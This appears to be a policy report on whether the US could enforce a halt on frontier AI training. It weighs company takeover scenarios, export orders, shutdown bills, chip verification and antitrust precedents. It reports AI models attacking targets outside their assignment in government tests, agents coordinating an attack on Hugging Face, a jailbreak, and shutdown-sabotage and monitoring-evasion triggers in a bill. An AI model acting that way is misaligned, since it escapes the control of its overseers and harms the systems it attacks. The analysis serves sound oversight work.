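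- The company designs its own weapons with AI and builds them with robots, so that no human worker can report what is happening. In Forethought's example, a government tries to break up a monopolist, and the chief executive responds by ordering a fleet of small drones.

A halt would do most to prevent the secret army. Building an army today takes years and thousands of people, and Forethought expects any government would notice and stop it. A secret army would be possible only if AI could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

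Secret loyalties would become harder to spread, because a company could no longer train a series of ever more capable models. But they would still be possible. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets owners retrain old models within a limit, so a company could alter a model before selling it to a ministry.

A halt on training would do the least against hacking, because existing models are already good at it. Governments could lower the risk by not buying autonomous weapons, but the halt would not forbid those purchases.

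### What AI could do in 2026

OpenAI rates the dangers of its models under its Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber capability. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, but this one gave OpenAI a reason to restrict what it sells.

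The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust.

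The test shows that AI's ability to hack is growing faster than people's ability to control it. A chief executive who wanted to use Astra as a weapon would have a capable hacker that sometimes attacked targets no one had assigned. Everything in the test was simulated, however, so it does not show that Astra could break into a well-defended military network.

AI has also become good at persuasion. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations. The donors gave real money, which makes the result more convincing than a survey of opinions.

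Still, it is easier to persuade people to donate than to give up their political rights. Hadshar's interviewer mentioned research finding that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar expects this to change once people rely on AI to select and summarise the news. Neither had evidence about what would happen then. A company could use its own AI to lobby every member of a legislature individually, but its opponents could do the same unless it kept the best model for itself.

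The share of AI research done by AI is the most important factor in the timing of a halt, because a company whose models improve themselves could leave its rivals far behind. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The exact figure is not very reliable because the company used its own models to make these ratings, but employees' accounts also suggest rapid change. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes Nat McAleese of Anthropic, who had barely written a line of code since the company released its Fable model in June. It also quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who thinks Anthropic relies too much on Claude and does not realise how many bugs Claude introduces.

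If Anthropic's figure is roughly right, people still led about three quarters of the work in August. They could resign, refuse or talk to a journalist. A halt on training would come before the company could operate without them, though perhaps only shortly before.

### Models that only their makers can use

Suppose a law forbade companies to release more capable models but let them keep training and using such models internally. The public would see no further progress, but each new model would help the company's engineers build the next one, write software and plan strategy. After a year or two, regulators using publicly available AI would be trying to supervise companies whose internal models were much more capable.

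Companies already use their models internally before releasing them. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the delay before release was months long and that no rule required companies to disclose what these unreleased models could do. A pause that stopped only releases would extend that delay to years.

Several companies withheld or restricted models in 2026:

- Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while its own researchers used it to automate much of their work.
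- Anthropic released Fable in June with safeguards that stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. At first it hid the safeguards from users, but it disclosed them after widespread outrage. Its own staff could use Fable for the same research.
- OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

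*The coup that arrived early*, an essay on the AI risk forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating Anthropic's announcement of Mythos as the moment when Forethought's warning came true. Anthropic did have a powerful model that the public could not use, which is one of the conditions Forethought describes. But Forethought was writing about AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, military strategy and other skills needed to seize a state, and nobody has shown that Mythos can do this.

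There are good reasons to restrict such models, since a public release could help criminals attack hospitals or banks. Transformer argues that the company's motive should matter less than who gets to decide. A company worried about safety and one that wants to protect its lead may behave the same from the outside.

Governments know little about what happens inside the companies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that federal regulation is very light, so AI companies decide for themselves when to disclose worrying behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine internal models and unpublished evidence about the risks. The companies could decide which of this evidence METR made public, but they had no editorial control over its report.

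The White House's testing framework may encourage companies to use models internally without releasing them. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the government reportedly wants companies to submit a model only when it is as close to public release as possible, and their employees must stop using it once they submit it. So a company that wants its engineers to keep using a new model has a reason to delay submitting it. If the company never plans to release the model, it may never have to submit it.

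A halt on training would avoid most of this problem, because companies would have no new frontier models to hide. But it would not affect unreleased models they had already trained. If lawmakers announced the starting date months in advance, every leading company would have a strong reason to finish its largest training run before then. One company could then enter the halt with a model that its rivals lacked and could not legally match. To prevent this, the law would have to cover internal use as well as training. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones is much weaker than such a law.

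### Getting more out of existing models

Even a strict halt on training might not stop power from shifting for years, because companies and governments have only begun to use the models they have and could learn to use them better. Asia Times argues that the most serious risk is the power over information that a few companies and states are already gaining, rather than a superintelligence that escapes human control.

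A halt would limit how skilled each model could become, but not how many copies a company could run. Suppose a company uses half its chips for training and half to run copies for customers and staff. After a halt, it could use all its chips to run copies, doubling the number. If it then doubled its number of chips, as the draft treaty might allow, it could run four times as many copies as before the halt.

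More copies of the model would help with work that a company can divide up, such as searching software for flaws, watching millions of people or writing to every voter, but not with tasks that the model cannot do at all. Large groups of AI agents can already work together. AFP reported in August that nearly 700 had coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

So power would probably continue to shift during a halt, but more slowly and less far than if models kept improving. Governments could buy many of the same models, and they would have years to change their laws before much more capable ones appeared. Hadshar says she would expect institutions to respond in time if change continued at today's pace, but she doubts it will stay that slow. A halt would make the slower pace more likely.

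The end of a halt could be more dangerous than the halt itself. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause makes a sudden jump in capability more likely, which would concentrate immense power in one or a few AI systems. The jump could come from companies collecting chips and improving their methods while they wait. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run after three years would achieve as much as one 27 times larger at the start of the halt, and the company with the most chips would benefit most.

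This is a good reason to raise the limit in small steps when a halt ends. It is a weaker reason not to halt at all, because leading companies could also make a sudden jump without a halt if their AI became able to do most of their research.

### Companies have no armies

A sceptic might object that AI companies have no soldiers. The police could arrest their founders, and their data centres are large, immobile and dependent on outside electricity. Even a company with an excellent model would need people or machines to defend it.

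Forethought replies that a successful coup may need only a small force. 80,000 Hours cites the 60 troops who removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But these plotters belonged to the national army and succeeded because other soldiers did not intervene. Soldiers would probably be much less willing to stand aside for drones owned by a software company. Such coups also almost never happen in established democracies, and neither country was one.

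A company would have a better chance if the army already used the company's AI in weapons or relied on it for advice. Forethought imagines hackers breaking into an army's AI adviser and making it tell every officer that a coup has already succeeded. This would be hard to do as long as people carry the weapons and can call one another.

A company might not need force if the government depended on that company to function. Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue, but political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to choose their candidates. Voters get generous payments from the state, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She said democracy would have to collapse in spirit for the worst of this to happen, but not necessarily in form.

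Companies could gain influence during a halt, because even today's models can help a party choose its candidates or a ministry draft its laws. But this would take years, and people could resist along the way. Party members could reject the candidates, and a ministry could switch to another supplier if a good enough one still existed.

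## The tools a government has against an AI company

Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, staff and main data centres in the United States, so American courts and police can reach nearly everything they own. But no federal law lets an official order a company to stop training a model. When the Trump administration acted against Anthropic in 2026, it used one law about exports and two about government purchasing.

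| Tool | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Court review | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order (proposed) | A serious AI incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | Probably days | Probably the usual review of agency orders | Training; models only the developer uses |
| Export controls | A national security concern | Commerce Department | Hours | Very limited | Training; use by Americans at home |
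| Supply-chain designation | A finding that a supplier endangers government systems | Head of a department | Days to decide, months to carry out | Yes, but judges defer to the department | Private customers |
| Limits on chips and electricity | Sales abroad; building or powering a data centre | Commerce; energy regulators, states and towns | Months or years | Varies | Chips already running at home |
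| Consumer and competition law | Deception, unfair harm or restraint of trade | Federal Trade Commission, Justice Department, states | Months or years | Full | Dangerous training that breaks neither kind of law |
| Emergency powers and takeover | War or national emergency | President, usually with authority from Congress | Days to order | Yes | Staff who resign |

### A power to order a shutdown

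A licensing law would require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model, while a stop-order law would let them proceed unless an official intervened. Congress has passed neither for frontier AI, although Amodei asked for a stop-order law on 30 November. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he wants the government to be able to halt development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily. He would also bar companies, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train new ones, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has set itself.

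The AI Kill Switch Act would create a narrower power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the revenue must come from a particular model rather than a product line, a new model would be exempt when it first went on sale, when officials know least about it.

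Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the events that would allow an order under the act. An AI system would qualify if it sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or gained access to its own weights without permission. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage would also count. Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by making the company cut the system's computing power or disable one ability.

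Homeland Security would depend on the company to carry out an emergency order, since it could not shut off the company's systems itself. Officials would check compliance through audits and on-site inspections. A company that defied the order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's reported third-quarter revenue averages about $183 million a day, so the maximum fine would take roughly a ninth of it. That would be a substantial loss, but a company that expected to win a decisive lead might pay it.

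The bill probably would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which prompted it. That attack began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Lawmakers could fix this by covering internal use, but officials could still use the bill only in emergencies. They could shut down a product that had gone wrong, but could not stop a training run that had not yet caused harm.

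Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the power would work even in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong for attacks that last minutes but matters much less for a pause, because training a frontier model takes weeks or months and an order that arrived a few days late would still stop most of the training.

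As of 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, so he will have more influence in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a shutdown bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, so about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats.

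### The export order of June 2026

American export law covers technology as well as goods. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An export order can therefore restrict what a company shows its own foreign employees in the United States.

In June 2026 Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public and offering Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group. On 12 June the US government directed the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

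Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers rather than try to sort customers by nationality. Its other models stayed on sale. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the case was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon reported it, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that the flaws found in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Officials published no evidence to the contrary, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

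Talks between Anthropic and the government continued for two weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed the company to give Mythos to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending an 18-day suspension. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. According to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the company had promised in return to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these and future models.

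So an agency took two products away from hundreds of millions of users within hours. It also gained some influence over later releases without a statute granting it. By then, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request, without a public order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

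The case did not settle whether such orders are legal, because Anthropic obeyed and negotiated instead of challenging the government's reading of the law in court. A challenge might have been difficult, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the ordinary review of agency action, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a clear process set out in a statute. The Hungarian outlet Mandiner reports that Lieu also objected to the method, complaining that Commerce had awkwardly resorted to an export law.

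An export order is a poor way to enforce a halt on training. The order of 12 June did not forbid Anthropic to train its next model or stop its American engineers from using Fable and Mythos. It worked so well because the company had foreign customers and staff and could not quickly separate them from everyone else. A company that learned to check nationality could keep selling to Americans under the next such order. An export order is better suited to taking an existing model off the world market, which a halt on training would not do.

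### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic's other dispute with the government began with a $200 million contract. The company was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

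National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that on 27 February 2026 Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they meant to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using the products in work for the department.

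Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The two definitions of a supply-chain risk differ in one important respect:

- Section 3252 of the military code concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that this did not describe a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).
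- The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled by two votes to one that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without any bad motive.

The department had to prove little, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

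Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant one, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The parties do not appear to have settled, and the exclusion remains in force.

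The department decided within days, but the courts took almost six months in one case and almost seven in the other. That delay would favour a government enforcing a halt, as long as judges let its order stand in the meantime. The government also needed to win under only one of the two statutes it used. A company fighting a halt would probably face several orders under different laws and have to defeat them all.

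However, the designation gave the government little leverage, and Anthropic kept its restrictions. The whole contract was worth about 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and the designation did not stop the company from listing its shares eight months later. The greater threat was that contractors might drop Claude altogether to avoid legal trouble, but there is little sign of this in Anthropic's sales. Procurement bans would work better against a company that depends on public money. Hegseth was also trying to remove limits on the use of AI, so the case is evidence of how strong the tool is, but not of how useful it would be for safety.

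### Chips and electricity

A government that controls chips can, in principle, limit what every developer trains. But American chip controls mostly cover sales to foreigners, so they would not stop an American company from filling another data centre in Texas with chips.

The controls do reach some computing abroad. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires a licence for certain shipments to centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence if it starts renting its existing chips to such a company.

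Congress is considering tighter controls on chip exports. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted. A later version of the bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act and other bills might also become part of the annual defence bill.

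Enforcement has been slow even under existing rules. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that allegedly helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, and it did not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Officials took about a year longer to act against Megaspeed than to switch off Fable, though Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

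Control over electricity is more local. New data centres need land, permits and grid connections, which towns, states and utility regulators can refuse or delay. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The federal proposals mainly concern who pays. One would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, and another would tell the federal energy regulator to protect other customers from higher bills.

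These measures could slow the growth of computing power over several years. They would do very little about existing data centres, and the company with the most chips might welcome rules that made it hard for competitors to build. Officials could enforce a halt by cutting off a data centre's power, but hospitals and ministries that use models running there would lose access to them.

### Consumer and competition law

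The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers or cause them substantial harm they cannot reasonably avoid. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation of the leading AI companies in the summer of 2026, which the agency confirmed on 30 September. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, each more than 50 pages long.

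The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* on 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to list its shares. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring substantial costs and force changes to the design of its models. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), people at other AI companies received similar demands. The latest reports, from early November, give no date for the testimony and mention no enforcement action against either company.

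The FTC may never want to stop an AI company. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* quotes a senior official saying that the United States must win the race to superintelligence and that nothing in the investigation should hinder that effort. But the FTC's demands for information are useful even if no penalty follows, because they can produce internal records of incidents that a company would prefer to keep private, and a company that lies in response risks prosecution.

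State governments can use similar laws without waiting for the federal government. In mid-October, eight states sued OpenAI for alleged violations of consumer protection law. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the suit as one of several under way over AI safety. Because OpenAI can contest each claim in court, these cases are slower than an export order but much harder to dismiss as arbitrary.

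Competition law deals more directly with market power. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, wanted to know whether these ties let dominant firms exert "undue influence". Such an inquiry can lead to a lawsuit against a merger or an exclusive contract, but antitrust cases take years.

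Neither antitrust law nor consumer protection law forbids dangerous training as such. A company could train a model far above the limit set by a halt, use it only internally and tell customers nothing false. The FTC would then struggle to find a consumer the company had deceived. During a halt, these laws would be more useful for other purposes, such as stopping the owner of the best legal model from buying its competitors.

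### Emergency powers and public takeover

Presidents have broader powers in an emergency, but Congress designed those powers mostly to obtain supplies or deal with foreign threats. The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president make companies put government orders first. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The law that allows economic sanctions in a national emergency applies only to transactions with some foreign interest, so it does not clearly cover an American company training a model at home with its own money.

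In April 1952, President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorised the seizure. A president who seized an AI company on his own authority would probably meet the same objection. Today's judges might be more deferential if the danger were greater, but relying on that would be a large risk for the government.

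Congress could authorise a takeover of an AI company, but the Constitution would require fair compensation. For Anthropic alone, that could exceed $1 trillion unless a halt had already lowered its share price. The government could instead buy a smaller stake, as it has done at other technology firms, but a minority stake would not give it the power to stop a training run.

Unlike the other tools, a takeover would give the state the company's models as well as control over the company. Officials would get the chips and the weights, but not necessarily the people who know how to run the models safely, since employees can resign.

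### What an enforcer has to see

All these powers depend on information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to get it. The paper focuses mainly on two governments checking each other, but many of the methods would also work for a government checking its own companies.

Inspectors must first find the chips. Officials would track them from the factory, as in the draft treaty. Scher and Thiergart consider this more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because a developer can spread a training run over many buildings. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras. Servers around the world could locate future chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, since the delay limits how far away a chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted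 the key could fake the chip's location.

Then the inspector must find out what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data centre records every job, inspectors verify a sample of the jobs, and the operator shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate the draft treaty assumes. A forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.3% of the 876 million the centre has in a year. That is equivalent to about 320 chips working all year. To rule out such a run by accounting alone, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7% of the centre's computing. A stricter cap would be harder to verify this way, since a cap of 10²⁴ operations would require them to account for more than 99.97%.

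Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a trained model for customers send out little more than text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. These limits require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code, but inspectors must be able to visit and monitor the hardware.

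Another proposal would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the job the company had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before anyone could use them.

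Internal use may be the hardest to observe, because a company running a secret model for its own engineers uses the same chips in much the same way as one serving customers. Inspectors would need to know which model is running as well as how much computing it uses. If security measures kept the model's weights from leaving a data centre, inspectors could concentrate on that site. They would still have to check that the model running there was the one the company had declared. Tests for dangerous abilities are also still unreliable.

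A home state has some advantages over the foreign inspectors that Scher and Thiergart imagined. It can demand documents, question employees under oath and prosecute those who lie. The US government, for example, can install cameras in an American data centre without negotiating with another country. Scher and Thiergart also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, because an engineer can reveal a secret training run that no instrument has detected.

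### Whether the state has the capacity

Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in Australia, doubts that states have enough leverage to enforce a halt. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, he argues that inspectors cannot examine a model as they would a nuclear reactor, since data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread across the world economy. He points out that China's chipmaker SMIC was producing advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter American controls. He also notes that Anthropic could comply with the June order only by switching off its models for everyone, and that competing systems had the same weakness.

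His first example is good evidence about rival states, but American officials have far more power over a company in San Francisco than over one in Shanghai. His second example supports him less than he thinks, because the government had enough power in June but used it imprecisely. The company obeyed the order at once, and the effect was far larger than the wording required.

The case that the government has low capacity is stronger on expertise. The government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, Anthropic's supplier and competitor. Anthropic says officials worked with it to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release, yet the government suspended the model soon after it came out. Either the testers missed the problem or other officials judged it differently, and neither explanation suggests that the government knew exactly what it was dealing with.

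US agencies also have few staff to use these tools. In recent years the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has had several hundred employees to cover all controlled technologies. The Federal Trade Commission has had a little over a thousand to cover consumer protection and competition across the whole economy. Few of these employees are AI engineers, and the leading AI companies can pay engineers much more than an agency can.

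Nat Purser, who works at an institute that supports compulsory audits of frontier developers, says in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. The facts of an incident can also be hard to establish. Ferguson said the logs showed that AI systems had followed instructions rather than acted on their own. OpenAI's test had told its models to look for advanced ways to break into systems, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. An agency needs people who can read those logs to decide whether a company was at fault.

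However, the British AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show that a public body can produce the kind of facts a regulator needs. The institute relied on OpenAI for access before release, but a law could require companies to provide it. A pause would also ease the shortage of expertise somewhat, because new models would stop arriving every few months and inspectors could spend years learning how the existing ones behave.

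The staff a government needs depends on what it tries to enforce. Ordinary inspectors with some training could count the chips at a few dozen large data centres. Checking what every chip is doing, or whether a company's internal model is the one it declared, requires specialists whom the government mostly lacks. It could partly make up for this shortage by protecting employees who report violations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that would protect AI workers in this way, went to a House committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee had not taken it up for amendment and a vote.

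## What earlier government action against technology giants achieved

The United States and China, home to nearly all the leading AI companies, have each acted against their own largest technology companies before. In each case the government wanted a rich company to give something up, although never to stop a technology. The cases still give a fair idea of how long such action takes and how much of its effect lasts.

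The times in the table are counted from the date the government filed suit for the American cases, from a speech by the company's founder for Ant, and from a raid on the company's offices for Alibaba.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy sought | Remedy obtained | Time taken | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (1974) | Used its local phone lines against rivals in long-distance calls and equipment | Separation of the local companies and the equipment maker | Separation of the local companies | 7.1 years to settlement, 9.1 to break-up | Competition in long-distance calls, higher local rates, mergers from the 1990s |
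| Microsoft (1998) | Used Windows to shut out rival software, above all browsers | Split into two companies | Rules of conduct, 2002 to 2011 | 2.1 years to a break-up order, reversed after 3.1; 4.5 to the rules | Disputed |
| Google search (2020) | Paid phone makers to make it the default search engine | Sale of the Chrome browser, data sharing, limits on payments | Limits on contracts, data sharing | 4.9 years to the remedies ruling; appeals pending | Too early to tell |
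| Google advertising (2023) | Tied its advertising tools together | Sale of its ad exchange | Rules of conduct for six years | 3.6 years to the remedies ruling | Too early to tell |
| Meta (2020) | Bought Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors | Break-up | None | 4.9 years to defeat; appeal pending | None so far |
| Ant Group (2020) | Regulatory risks in its financial business | Halt to its share sale | Halt to its share sale | 10 days | Founder gave up control in 2023 |
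| Alibaba (2020) | Made merchants choose between it and its rivals | End to the practice, fine | End to the practice, fine of 18.2 billion yuan | 3.5 months | Stronger rivals, large losses for investors |

### One break-up that happened and one that did not

By the 1970s AT&T was the largest company in the world. It owned most of America's local telephone companies, the main long-distance network and Western Electric, which made the equipment. Rival long-distance companies could reach customers only through the local lines, and AT&T's local companies could charge those rivals more than they charged AT&T.

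The Justice Department first sued AT&T in 1949. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the case ended in 1956 with a settlement that left the company intact. AT&T agreed instead to do business only in regulated communications, which kept it out of computing, though its managers did not think they had given up much.

The Justice Department sued AT&T again on 20 November 1974. The two sides spent two and a half years arguing over jurisdiction and access to documents, and the trial did not open until January 1981. That September the judge refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed repeated violations. Four months later AT&T settled. It gave up its local telephone companies, which were its least profitable part, and kept Western Electric. It also won permission to sell computers, which it badly wanted by then. Most newspapers called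 the deal a victory for AT&T. The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984.

Long-distance calls became much cheaper after the break-up of AT&T. Mark Rosenblum, an AT&T vice-president, testified in late 1995 that prices had fallen 66% after inflation (*Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum*). Nine companies offered service across all or nearly all of the country, and customers had changed company 27 million times in 1994. AT&T had a reason to describe its market as competitive, since regulators leave competitive markets alone, but the federal telephone regulator had just agreed that the company no longer dominated long-distance calls. The break-up probably didn't cause the whole fall in prices, because companies were also laying fibre-optic cable at the time. Local callers paid more than before and were less satisfied with the service.

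The separated companies then began to recombine. One of the seven regional companies created in 1984 bought two others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T for $16 billion and took its name. Another became the core of Verizon. The breakup took the government nine years of work, or 35 counting from the first suit, and kept the industry more divided for about twenty years.

In 1997 the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows. Within about two months, a judge ordered Microsoft to stop tying the two together. An appeals court overturned that order in June 1998, but the department and a group of states had already filed a much broader case on 18 May. The judge put the new case on a fast track and allowed each side only twelve main witnesses. On 7 June 2000 he ordered Microsoft to split into an operating-system company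 and an applications company.

On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's ruling in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out the break-up. The trial judge had refused to hear evidence on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters during the case. The Justice Department then dropped its effort to split the company. A new judge approved rules of conduct in November 2002, an appeals court upheld them in June 2004, and the last of them expired in May 2011.

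Hardly anyone without a stake in the Microsoft case has judged its result. The Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credits the judgment with increasing competition among browsers and helping cloud computing and mobile devices develop. Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee (2005), in *U.S. v. Microsoft*, conclude that the remedies addressed the violations, but Schmalensee had testified for Microsoft at the trial. The president of the American Antitrust Institute, quoted in a blog post by the law firm Wells & Drew, called the remedy "a slap on the wrist" and noted that Windows still ran on about 90% of personal computers. Microsoft did lose its hold over how people reach the internet, but no one can say whether it would have lost it anyway once people bought smartphones.

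### The cases against Google and Meta

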